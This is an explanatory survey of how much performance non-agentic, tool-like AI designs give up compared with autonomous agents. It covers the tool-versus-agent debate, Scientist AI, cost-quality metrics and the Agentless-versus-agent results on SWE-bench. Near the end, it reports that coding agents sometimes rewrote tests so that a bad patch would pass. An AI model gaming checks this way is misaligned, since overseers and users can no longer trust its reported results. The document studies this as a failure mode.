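# Defining and Measuring the Performance Cost of Non-Agentic AI Designs

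## Tool-like designs, autonomous agents and the claim that autonomy performs better

In a non-agentic AI design, a model supplies answers, predictions or proposals, and a person or a prewritten program decides what happens next. It is usually contrasted with an autonomous agent, which is a model that runs in a loop, chooses actions, sees their results and decides when to stop. Developers can often build both from the same model, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2012 about how much a user loses by choosing the non-agentic design. Architectural cost is the net value lost by that choice on the same tasks with the same model, and it is negative when the non-agentic design does better.

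The comparison only makes sense if one separates the model from the software around it. The base model is the trained language model with its weights (the numbers set by training) fixed. It takes in text and produces text. Everything else belongs to the harness, which writes the prompts, stores what has happened so far, connects the model to other programs and applies a rule for stopping. The model acts through tool calls. The harness gives it a list of functions, such as one that looks up an order, and describes the inputs each one needs. When the model's output contains a correctly formatted request for a function, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, so the model never accesses the order database directly. The harness also determines whether a request to pay out money goes through, waits for a signature or fails, and a developer can change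 that without retraining the model.

Small changes to this layer can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang describe a coding agent that kept getting file locations wrong after it left its starting folder. The errors stopped when they changed the tool to accept only full file paths.

### From a single call to an autonomous agent

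Schluntz and Zhang distinguish workflows, in which prewritten code directs the model and its tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. A later guide, Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, makes the same distinction. Measuring any performance lost by non-agentic designs requires distinguishing two more arrangements, and a customer's refund request shows how all four differ.

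In a single call, a clerk pastes the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy into one prompt, and the model returns a recommendation and perhaps a draft reply. It uses no tools and takes no further steps. If the customer placed two orders and the clerk pasted in only one, the model cannot look up the other.

A fixed workflow automates the clerk's routine. One model call sorts the message into general question, refund request or technical problem, a step that Schluntz and Zhang give as an example of a workflow. Code then fetches the order, another call compares the customer's reason with the policy, code checks that the amount falls under a ceiling, and a last call writes the letter. The model's answers affect which branch the program takes, but the programmer wrote all the branches. The programmer may not have provided for some cases, such as a parcel that the courier left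 with a neighbour.

With step-by-step human approval, nobody has to specify the branches in advance. The model reads the message, proposes to check the courier's tracking page, then proposes a replacement instead of a refund. The harness might let the model look up an order without approval, but it holds each consequential proposal, such as paying out money, until a member of staff accepts it.

Without the hold, the same loop is an autonomous agent. It receives the complaint and a set of tools, looks up what seems relevant, issues the refund, updates the ticket, and stops when it decides the matter is closed or reaches a step limit. Schluntz and Zhang consider customer support a natural fit for agents, and note that several companies charge only for the cases their systems resolve. The other three arrangements are bounded designs, because in each a person or a program makes the final decision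 on the course of action.

The line between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. Schluntz and Zhang classify two designs as workflows even though a model determines part of what happens next in both. In the first, a central model breaks a task into subtasks that nobody specified beforehand and assigns them to other model calls. In the second, one model call criticises another's draft and sends it back for revision in a loop. Two evaluators who classified such a system differently could report different performance gaps from identical data.

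Schluntz and Zhang say that agentic systems, which they define to include both workflows and agents, often perform better but cost more and take longer. They recommend agents for open-ended problems where no one can predict the number of steps, but warn that agents' errors can compound. For many applications, they find that a single call with retrieved documents and worked examples is usually enough, so they advise developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. They base this advice on work with dozens of teams, but give no figures comparing a workflow and an agent running on the same model.

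### The dispute over tool AI

The argument about what bounded designs lose is older than the systems just described. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), his review of a charity concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute pictured AGI as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans, and Karnofsky objected that it simply assumed such a system would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but lets the driver decide whether to take it.

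Karnofsky described agents and tools as starting from the same calculation, which finds the action A that would maximise some parameter P given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Because most software separates calculation from execution, he thought that programmers could generally choose to display the result instead of acting on it, and that tool mode should be the default picture of how AGI would work. Some critics had told him that good scoring requires new data and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes D as fixed and can recommend collecting more data, and that people could drop particular review steps once experience had shown that the process worked without them.

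If Karnofsky's picture is right, a tool and an agent calculate equally well and find the same action A, so the tool's user loses only the time and effort of carrying it out. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disagrees, arguing in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools do worse at both the calculation and the execution.

The argument about execution relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when one step does not speed up. If a human reviewer accounts for a share h of the total time, making everything else infinitely fast multiplies the speed by at most 1/h. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm that can never run more than twice as fast as it does now because its overseer accounts for half the delay. Similarly, if a refund takes the model ten seconds and the clerk ninety, a model ten times faster cuts the total from 100 seconds to 91. The reviewer may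 also stop improving the results. Gwern writes that from around 2007, games of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent must match or beat the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and can therefore do whatever a tool can do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting does not help, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. Even if both conditions hold, the proof concerns the best possible agent. A particular model in a particular harness may choose badly when it has more actions available, and every extra step uses resources, so a bounded design can still perform better on real tasks.

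### What Gwern's mechanisms predict

The mechanisms that Gwern names are more useful for measurement than the proof, because each of them yields a prediction that someone could check.

One is choosing what to compute. Some cases need more computation than others, so a system that decides how long to compute, and on which parts of the input, should reach a given accuracy with less computation than one that uses the same amount on everything. An experimenter could give a model a fixed amount of computation for each refund case, then let it divide the same total among the cases itself, and compare the error rates. Gwern's evidence comes from inside neural networks, chiefly from attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. But attention is now standard in language models, so even a single call already has much of this advantage.

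Choosing what data to gather can bring far larger gains. Suppose the task is to find the cutoff on a line that separates two classes. With randomly drawn examples, the number needed to locate the cutoff to within an error ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval halves its uncertainty with each question, so the number it needs grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one per cent, random sampling needs on the order of a hundred examples, while the learner that chooses needs about seven. Gwern cites a result of this form from research on active learning, in which the learner picks its own examples. In deployed systems, a model that chooses its next lookup should therefore beat the same model working from a fixed packet of equally many records. The margin should be widest where the contents of one record determine which to open next.

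An autonomous system can also choose what to do, and acting produces information that no existing data set holds. A file of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a model trained on it would have nothing to learn from, whereas a system that tries its best movement, observes the result and tries again makes progress. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, began by predicting the moves of human players and became superhuman by playing against itself. A test of this benefit would compare a model's performance when it may run and revise its draft solution with its performance when it gets only one attempt.

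Gwern expects that the advantage will probably grow as hardware and data sets get bigger and tasks get harder, but concedes that agents are more difficult to build and can need much more computation to train. A larger reservation is that most of this evidence concerns learning. Self-play changed AlphaGo's weights, so even someone who used the finished network to pick a single move would have benefited from it. A user who chooses a tool-like harness over an agentic one for a fixed base model gives up only the part of the advantage that arises at run time.

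### Barak's reply

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) compares language models to a forklift, which has no aims of its own but lets its driver out-lift a champion weightlifter. He argues that the vast majority of the computation behind a language model goes into predicting how a text continues, and that the result is a general problem-solver that a person or an agent can direct. Answering Gwern, he wrote that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He did not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, but he claimed that even an agent gets most of its capability from prediction on static data. He put prediction's share of the training computation at 99.9% for a model like GPT-3.5.

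That figure reflects training practice at the time, and it falls as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It also measures a share of computation, which is different from a share of performance. Barak distinguishes intelligence from usefulness, and accepts that the brief final phase of training can make a huge difference to usefulness. He and Gwern could therefore both be right, since capability may come almost entirely from prediction and a bounded design may still leave much of that capability unused.

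In a 2023 thread, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, forum users tried to score the predictions. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI but thought that Gwern was winning, since developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. This shows that developers expected agents to be valuable, but it doesn't measure how much better the agents performed.

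### Scientist AI

All the designs described so far wrap different software around an ordinary model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training the model itself to be non-agentic. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), each a matter of degree. Its proposed design, Scientist AI, is meant to keep the intelligence, eliminate goal-directedness and leave very few affordances.

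It has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y. Ideally that probability is an average over all the theories T:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

The weight P(T | D) rises with how well a theory T fits the data D and falls exponentially with the length of the theory's description. In the refund case, such a system would return the probability that the courier lost the parcel, and a person or a separate rule would decide whether to pay. Each query has one correct output under the training objective, which is meant to keep the system from choosing an answer for its effect on the world.

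Running an ordinary model in a fixed workflow limits the actions it can take but leaves its trained dispositions in place, and one edit to the harness can restore those actions. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model trained only to match human text has no goals, but that developers typically add them afterwards through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on people's ratings. Scientist AI, by contrast, is meant never to acquire goals. Its designers acknowledge that a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, executing the answers with outside software and feeding back the observations.

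Comparing Scientist AI with a commercial agent would thus change both the base model and the harness, so the result would not isolate the cost of the architecture. The system is also unfinished. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail that checks other systems' actions. The full version requires training from scratch, with methods that by early 2025 researchers had tried only on short theories in narrow domains. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to pursue the work. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) covered LawZero's formal safety case for a non-agentic system that monitors and blocks other models. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that the Montreal institute Mila was still building the honest model.

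### What counts as tool-like

Helen Toner's *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* lists whether AIs will remain merely tools among the field's open disagreements. The question seems hard to settle with the definitions now in use. *Tool AI*, a forum wiki entry, defines the term circularly, as AI that its creators build to use as a tool. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the Anthropic post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison complains that most people who talk about "agents" assume that everyone else shares their definition.

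Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, looks like a tool only when considered one query at a time. Gwern points out that Google doubtless runs constant experiments on Maps users to increase usage, and that the routes Maps recommends alter the traffic it then measures. With the company's experiments included, Maps looks like a system that acts on the world and adjusts to the reward.

Asking who decides the next step is an improvement, because an evaluator can often find the answer in the harness's code. This test fails for the approval system, because the code looks the same whether the clerk studies each proposed refund or accepts them all unread. The difficulty has already stalled at least one attempt at a bet. A participant in an online debate forecast, with 85% confidence, that if AI systems came to write novels as good as published ones, they could do so while remaining about as tool-like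 as GPT-4, but admitted having no agreed way to test the last part. Another replied that almost the whole disagreement lay in giving "tool-like" a measurable meaning, which would take substantial scientific progress.

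## How to define the performance gap and put a price on it

An agent may complete more tasks than a fixed workflow only because it uses more computation. Language models can give different answers each time they attempt the same task, so a developer who can check answers automatically can raise accuracy just by running the model again. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero on one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

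Kapoor and colleagues then tested how much of published agents' scores retrying could explain. They re-ran three systems on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each system runs its own code and, when a test fails, debugs it, explores alternatives or reflects on the mistake before trying again. They compared these systems with a fixed workflow they wrote called warming, which calls the model up to five times, makes its output a little more random each time, and stops when the code passes the example tests. They found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the three systems. Two of the systems cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. HumanEval problems are easy, and they left open whether planning and reflection help on harder ones. But they argued that even evaluators who only want to identify good new designs should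 control for cost, because retrying improves scores without any new idea.

### Three measures of the gap

The simplest way to control for cost is to compare quality at equal spending. If an agent can spend up to c dollars per task and completes a share Q_A(c) of tasks acceptably, and a bounded design with the same allowance completes Q_B(c), the gap is Q_A(c) − Q_B(c). This measure suits a user with a fixed budget, but the gap depends on the budget. At a few cents, the agent may run out of money before it has read the relevant files. At $10, a single call can't use the extra money unless the evaluator allows many attempts and has a way to choose among the answers.

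An evaluator who cuts agents off without warning will also understate what they can do with the same money. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) tested a Gemini 3 Flash agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With a budget of 50 tool calls, the agent resolved 55.4% of the issues when the harness kept it informed of its remaining budget. That was 18.6 percentage points more than without the reminders, at a similar cost.

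Small test sets make quality differences hard to detect. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) calculate the smallest gap that a test can detect as statistically significant when two systems attempt the same tasks. Suppose the systems get different results on m tasks and one of them wins every time. If they were equally good, the chance of a split this lopsided would be 2 × (1/2)^m, which first falls below the usual 5% threshold at m = 6. On a set of 48 software issues, six is a gap of 12.5 percentage points. In practice, each system solves some issues that the other misses, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that the true gap would have to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

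An evaluator can instead fix the quality and compare the spending. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) divide the expected cost of an attempt by its chance of success to get the expected cost of one correct answer. A system that costs 10 cents a try and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is wrong for a system that makes the same mistake every time, and it leaves out the cost of checking which answer is correct. If a bounded design never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass on that problem is infinite, and so is its average over any set that includes the problem. Erol and colleagues avoid this by including a human expert among the options, so that the expert's fee caps the cost.

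Both comparisons require the evaluator to pick a level of spending or quality, but a cost-quality frontier does not. The evaluator runs each design at many settings, plots quality against cost, and discards any setting that a cheaper one matches or beats on quality. The gap is the distance between the agents' frontier and the bounded designs' frontier. Kapoor and colleagues join neighbouring points with straight lines, because a user can reach any point on a line, on average, by sending some tasks to one system and the rest to the other.

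The vertical distance between the two curves is the difference in quality at each budget, and the horizontal distance is the difference in spending at each level of quality. A single average distance is misleading if the curves cross, because bounded designs may then be better at low budgets and agents at high ones. Many points on a frontier may also be there by luck. Srinivasan and Menzies re-analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent test results, and compared each system on the frontier with the next more expensive one. Across seven benchmarks, 27 of the 35 comparisons showed no statistically detectable gain in accuracy. On the software issues, one run cost $34.16 and the leader cost $170.78. The leader scored 14.6 points higher, but the data were not sufficient to show either that it was better or that the two were equal.

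Frontiers drawn in dollars also go out of date when prices change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when measured by tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), but in only one when measured by dollars. OpenAI had cut the price of another model, o3, by 80% since its release. Comparing two designs on the same model reduces this problem, but the price per token still varies, because an agent typically resends its growing history at every step and providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored in a cache. Srinivasan and Menzies therefore recalculated costs by pricing new input, cached input, writing to the cache and output separately. For one agent run, they got $41.76 instead of the leaderboard's $489.29, apparently because the original accounting had counted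 cached tokens twice.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison changes who or what chooses the next step and as little else as possible. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful precedent. It compares a single agent with several cooperating copies of a model, keeping the model, tools, step limits, answer format, grader and cost accounting the same. To isolate the performance lost to the architecture, an evaluator should hold constant the model's weights, the tools, the available information, the token budget, the grader and the tuning effort.

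Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change even the weights without changing the model name. To show how much harnesses matter, they also cite two web-browsing runs that cost $171 and $1,577 but differed by two percentage points in accuracy. However, one run used GPT-5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4, so an unknown part of the difference comes from the models.

Deciding what information each design gets takes more thought, because finding information is part of an agent's job. In the refund case, both designs should be able to query the same order database, but they needn't read the same records. A mistake should be attributed to the workflow's architecture if its programmer never thought to look for a second order, but not if the evaluator gave only the agent access to the database. Test answers can also leak into a design's prompt. The leaderboard team had to discard one customer-service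 agent's results because its prompt contained examples from the test.

The token budget works best as a common ceiling, with each design's cost calculated from the tokens it actually uses. Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each agent run but let each multi-agent system decide how many runs to start, and one of them used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent. Their accuracy figures alone therefore don't show how the designs compare at equal token use, although the paper also reports the token counts.

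Formatting can bias grading. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, systems are supposed to leave the answer blank when they cannot find the information. One harness on the leaderboard instructed models to give an answer anyway and signal the failure separately, so they sometimes returned an explanation where the grader required a blank, which lowered their accuracy scores.

Tuning effort is probably the hardest thing to equalise. Kapoor and colleagues compared harnesses built for a particular test with a general-purpose one running the same models. The specialised harnesses did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and 11 of 12 on software issues. A comparison between a workflow that engineers have tuned for months and an off-the-shelf agent will therefore mostly measure the difference in tuning. One remedy is to give both teams the same number of hours and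 the same practice tasks, then test on tasks neither has seen.

The consequences of choosing the next step may vary, including the number of calls, the order of the tools, the files opened and the stopping point. The result may still hold only for the model tested. For example, on the leaderboard's web tasks, Claude models did better with one browsing harness and OpenAI's models with another.

### The net value of a task

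A frontier does not tell a user whether five more points of accuracy are worth another dollar. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, solve this by putting a price on everything. They score a system by adding up its compute bill and a charge for each second of delay, each error and each refusal to answer. The price of an error is the amount of cash that would leave the user indifferent between taking the money and avoiding the error. Adding the value of finished work and the cost of human time gives the net value of one task:

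N = qB − T − wh − dt − L

Here q is the chance of an acceptable result, and B is what that result is worth. T is the compute bill, w is the hourly wage, and h is the hours of human work. d is the cost of an hour's delay, and t is the number of hours from start to finish. L is the expected loss from harmful errors. The architectural cost is N for the agent minus N for the bounded design.

When compute is the only cost, N = qB − T, and systems with equal net value lie on a straight line of slope 1/B on the plot of quality against cost. The best system lies where the highest of these lines touches the frontier. Zellinger and Thomson prove more generally that, under certain regularity conditions, trying every possible set of prices recovers the whole frontier. The best system can change with the prices. On hard mathematics questions, they found that reasoning models, which work through a problem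 at length before answering, were worth their extra cost once an error cost more than one cent. When they charged $10 for each minute of delay, the threshold rose to $10 per error.

The formula separates harmful errors from ordinary failures. An agent that gives up on booking a flight only fails to earn B, while one that books it with the wrong credit card causes a loss that someone has to repair. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents make that mistake in the leaderboard's tests and note that web benchmarks would score both outcomes as zero.

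It is easy to count the same cost twice. Time a person spends correcting a draft before anyone uses it belongs in h, and the damage from an error that gets through belongs in L. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) abandons an earlier metric for the time AI saves, partly because it added the time spent redoing failed work to completion times that already included it.

The compute bill can be a very small part of the total. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models with human experts on professional tasks for which the expert's time cost $361 on average. On compute alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. Adding $86 for an expert to review each result, and the full cost of redoing the 61% that did not beat the human version, reduced that to 1.18 times. With the same costs added, the older GPT-4o went from 5,172 times cheaper to slightly more expensive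 than not using a model. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, so it has no equivalent of L.

To see how the terms combine, suppose an acceptable result is worth $200, human time costs $60 an hour, and each hour of delay costs $2.

| | Agent | Bounded design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the result (qB) | 0.80 × $200 = $160 | 0.85 × $200 = $170 |
| Compute (T) | $6 | $1 |
| Human time (wh) | 0.25 × $60 = $15 | 1 × $60 = $60 |
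| Delay (dt) | 0.5 × $2 = $1 | 3 × $2 = $6 |
| Expected loss from harmful errors (L) | $8 | $1 |
| **Net value (N)** | **$130** | **$102** |

The bounded design succeeds more often, uses less compute and does less harm, but it takes 45 more minutes of someone's time, which leaves an architectural cost of $28. That cost would fall to zero if the person needed 32 minutes instead of an hour, or if the hourly wage fell to about $23. It would also be zero if an acceptable result were worth $760, because the bounded design's higher success rate would then make up for the extra labour.

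The gap also disappears if the agent's expected loss rises from $8 to $36. If harmful errors occur in 2% of the agent's tasks, an expected loss of $8 means that the average error costs $400, and the bounded design becomes the better choice once the average error costs more than $1,800. Lijo recommends reporting break-even prices like this because the right price for an error varies from one user to another. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Health economists use the same reasoning when they compare the cost of a treatment with its health benefits.

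Published results rarely include everything the formula needs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard reports q and T but not how long agents took, because running so many at once caused delays that ordinary users would not face. The costs that Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated do not include human review, which determines the result in the invented example.

Scores that leave out some of the terms can reverse the ranking. Cost-of-pass ignores the hour of human work in the example, so it comes to $7.50 for the agent and $1.18 for the bounded design. *AgentSLABench* (2026) multiplies success by a penalty for each overrun in time, money or memory. A system that takes twice the permitted time and spends twice the permitted money keeps a quarter of its score. But a system gains nothing by coming in under its limits, so the score does not reflect differences in cost between designs that stay within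 them, even if one costs a tenth as much as the other.

A weighted cost for agents' work appears in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* by Yin and Feng (2026), who study agents that estimate how much effort a task needs before starting. The cost of an agent's whole sequence of actions is

C = αT_lat + βN_tok + γN_tool + δN_file

where the four quantities are seconds elapsed, tokens, tool calls and files read in full. The default weights are 1, 0.02, 0.5 and 1.5. This covers roughly the same ground as T and dt, in arbitrary units instead of dollars, and has no terms for human time, harm or the value of the result. On its own it would reward failure. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, a rigid search-and-edit routine had an average cost of 17.2, against 18.6 for Yin and Feng's own method, but completed only 67% of the tasks while theirs completed all of them. They therefore report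 success separately. They also redrew the weights 4,000 times, and their method remained the cheapest of those that completed every task in 99.8% of the draws. An evaluator could test N in the same way, by varying B, w and d and reporting how often the sign of the gap changes.

### How the choice of tasks decides the answer

An average architectural cost of $28 could come from a gap of $28 on every task, or from half the tasks favouring the agent by $100 and the other half favouring the bounded design by $44. In the second case, the user should sort the tasks and run both designs. Fu and colleagues found large reversals of this kind in their multi-agent comparison. One system, ChatEval, trailed the single agent by 1.7 points over ten benchmarks combined. It was 22 points ahead on following detailed instructions, but scored 4% on a set of competition mathematics problems where the single agent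 scored 49%. Yin and Feng's method was 16% cheaper on average than a strong alternative that looked up the relevant files, but more wasteful on edits that affected a whole repository.

The choice of average can determine whether a tool appears to save time or add it. Lijo constructs a case in which a tool makes the typical task take 10.5% longer but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it helps most on the longest tasks. Total hours are usually more relevant to a manager who has to pay wages.

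A randomised trial can miss tasks that people are unwilling to do without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, had software developers submit tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR concluded that its estimates of the time saved were probably too low. A trial that randomly assigned work to agents or workflows would have the same problem once people came to regard certain jobs as impractical without an agent. METR also found it hard to record human hours, because some developers worked on something else while their agents ran.

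Evaluators can also distort the mix of tasks. To save money, some test only on tasks of medium difficulty, which show the differences between systems most clearly. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest software issues cost $4.38 per attempt and the medium ones $2.59, so testing only on the medium ones understated the cost of the full set by about 20%.

The way a test groups its questions can matter even more. NovelQA gives the model all its questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared a model that reads the whole book with a system that first retrieves the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate, and retrieval cost half as much under the test's rules. When users asked their questions one at a time, and the model had to reread the book for each one, retrieval cost less than a twentieth as much.

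N does not include the cost of building the workflow. If building it costs K dollars more than setting up the agent, and it handles n tasks, the architectural cost per task rises by K/n. Suppose the agent's expected loss in the invented example were $46, which would put the bounded design $10 ahead on each task. A workflow that cost an extra $5,000 to build would then need 500 tasks to pay for itself. Kapoor and colleagues made such a trade in practice when they paid for an automated search for cheaper prompts for a question-answering system. The search cut the system's running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B at similar accuracy, and it had paid for itself after 1,350 tasks.

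A workflow may not last long enough to recover its cost. STeP, which led the WebArena test of web tasks in 2024, used hand-written routines. One routine found a user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address, so someone would have to pay to rewrite it if the site changed its address format.

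## Fixed pipelines against agents in software repair

Software repair is a good area for comparing fixed pipelines with agents because researchers have built both for the same tasks and automated tests can grade the results. Most comparisons use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The original version has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024, *SWE-bench Multimodal*). Each task begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that a developer later resolved. The system receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue.

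The grader then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests, which the system does not see, fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is in place, so they check whether the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that nothing else broke. An issue counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and nobody reviews the code itself. The resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

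Two smaller subsets, Lite and Verified, are more widely used. Lite has 300 self-contained issues, mostly bugs, and is cheaper to run. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) read all 300 for *Agentless* and found that 4.3% contained the exact fix in the issue text, while 10% left out essential information, such as the wording of an error message that the tests required. Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), has 500 issues. According to SWE-bench's website, human annotators checked that each had a clear description, correct tests and enough information to solve it.

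### How Agentless works

Xia and colleagues doubted that software repair needed autonomous agents, so they built a fixed workflow called Agentless to test this. Its three stages are finding the code to change, writing candidate fixes and choosing one. The version they tested used GPT-4o throughout.

The search narrows from files to functions to lines. The program first prints the project's folders and file names as an indented tree, and the model lists the files that probably need editing. Since names can be misleading, the program also searches by content. It cuts the files into chunks, turns each chunk into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and finds the chunks closest to the issue text. It then merges the files from both searches and keeps three. For 81.7% of the issues in Lite, these files included the places the developer had edited.

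Next, the model gets a skeleton of each file, mainly the headers of its classes and functions, and picks the relevant ones. When Xia and colleagues gave it the complete files instead, this step cost over seven times as much and missed the right location more often. The model then reads the full code of the parts it picked and names the exact places to edit. By this point, the search has narrowed from about 3,400 lines to about 200. The program runs this last step four times and keeps the four answers separate. Each answer contains the right location for roughly half of the issues. If all four miss it, the program probably won't fix the issue, because no later step repeats the search.

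The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of locations, giving 40 candidates per issue. Each patch consists of a snippet to find and its replacement, which is cheaper and less error-prone than rewriting a file.

To choose among the candidates, the model writes up to 40 small tests meant to reproduce the bug. The program runs them on the unmodified code, discards those that don't reproduce the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests, except those the model flags as ones a correct fix could break. It keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests, then narrows these to the ones that pass the reproduction test, if any do. Finally, it strips out comments and formatting so that equivalent patches match, and submits the most common one.

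The selection stage strongly affects how many issues Agentless resolves. With voting alone, it resolved 77 of the 300 issues. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. For 126 issues, at least one of the 40 candidate patches was correct, so a perfect selector would have raised the resolve rate from 32% to 42%. Agentless produced a reproduction test for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed with the developer's own fix applied.

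### The agent loop and the 2024 result

In Agentless, the model never learns why a patch failed and cannot revise it. SWE-agent, developed at Princeton, instead gives the model a command line with special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next one, until it decides to submit. It may reproduce the bug, try a fix, run the tests, see them fail and look for the cause in another file. OpenHands, an open-source agent, runs a similar loop with different tools. Xia and colleagues objected that an agent can take 30 or 40 turns on an issue, and that one wrong step early on can spoil all the later ones.

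In 2024 Agentless, a fixed pipeline using GPT-4o, resolved 32.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 an issue, the best result of any open-source system at the time. With the same model, the agent SWE-agent resolved 18.3% at $2.53 an issue. That is about $2.20 per resolved issue for the pipeline and $13.80 for the agent, so the pipeline did clearly better on both resolve rate and cost. SWE-agent resolved 23.0% at $1.62 an issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the nine-point gap between that result and Agentless's does not measure the effect of the architecture, because the models differ.

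Other agents did better with the same model. MentatBot, a commercial agent that also used GPT-4o, resolved 38.0%, although its developers released neither its code nor its costs. Moatless, an open-source agent, resolved 24.7% at $0.14 an issue. Xia and colleagues also found that commercial agents beat Agentless on issues whose text gave no clue to the bug's location, where one would expect free exploration to help. They took the agents' scores from the leaderboard and published papers, so the comparison did not control for budget or tuning. Agentless's results showed that a pipeline could compete with the agents of 2024, and OpenAI later used it when presenting the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1.

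### A near-tie on the same model

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later made a better-controlled comparison, using the official Verified results of three systems that all ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands, an agent, resolved 265 of the 500 issues (53.0%). A newer version of Agentless, a fixed pipeline, resolved 254 (50.8%), and Tools Claude, Anthropic's own agent with a standard set of tools, resolved 245 (49.0%).

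OpenHands's 11-issue lead over Agentless could easily be due to chance. Agentless resolved 30 issues that neither agent did, so OpenHands must have resolved at least 41 that Agentless missed. If the two systems were equally good and disagreed on 71 issues, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 30 would happen nearly a quarter of the time. If they disagreed on more than 71, a lead of at least 11 would be even more likely to occur by chance.

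The three systems resolved similar numbers of issues, but not all the same ones. All three resolved 171 issues, and 335, or 67% of the benchmark, were resolved by at least one system. One or both agents resolved 81 issues that the pipeline missed. Not all of these can be credited to autonomy, because the two agents also differed from each other on 100 issues, of which OpenHands resolved 60 and Tools Claude 40. Details of the harness, or chance, can evidently change the outcome on many issues even when the model chooses every step.

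Systems with different architectures fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues read the records of 150 issues on which at least one system had failed. Just over half of Agentless's failures involved looking for the bug in the wrong place. About half of each agent's failures involved mistakes in the cycle of testing and revising, such as misreading the test output, repeating the same edit, or rewriting a test so that a bad patch would pass. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds but needed 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed ones, so a user pays for many steps that don't produce a fix.

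OpenHands resolved 25.3% of the issues where the developer had edited more than one file, compared with 18.3% for Agentless and 11.3% for Tools Claude. The Agentless pipeline did better than the Tools Claude agent on these issues, where pipelines ought to struggle most, even though only 6 of its 497 patches touched more than one file. It resolved 13 of the issues, 12 of them by editing a single file. Those 12 patches passed the tests, but Liu and colleagues warn that such minimal edits may be less general or harder to maintain than the developer's fix.

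### Where the pipeline failed to transfer

Every result so far comes from Python projects, and Agentless was designed for Python. Yang and colleagues tested Agentless on SWE-bench Multimodal, which has 619 issues from 17 JavaScript projects, such as mapping and charting libraries. Each issue includes an image in its description or tests.

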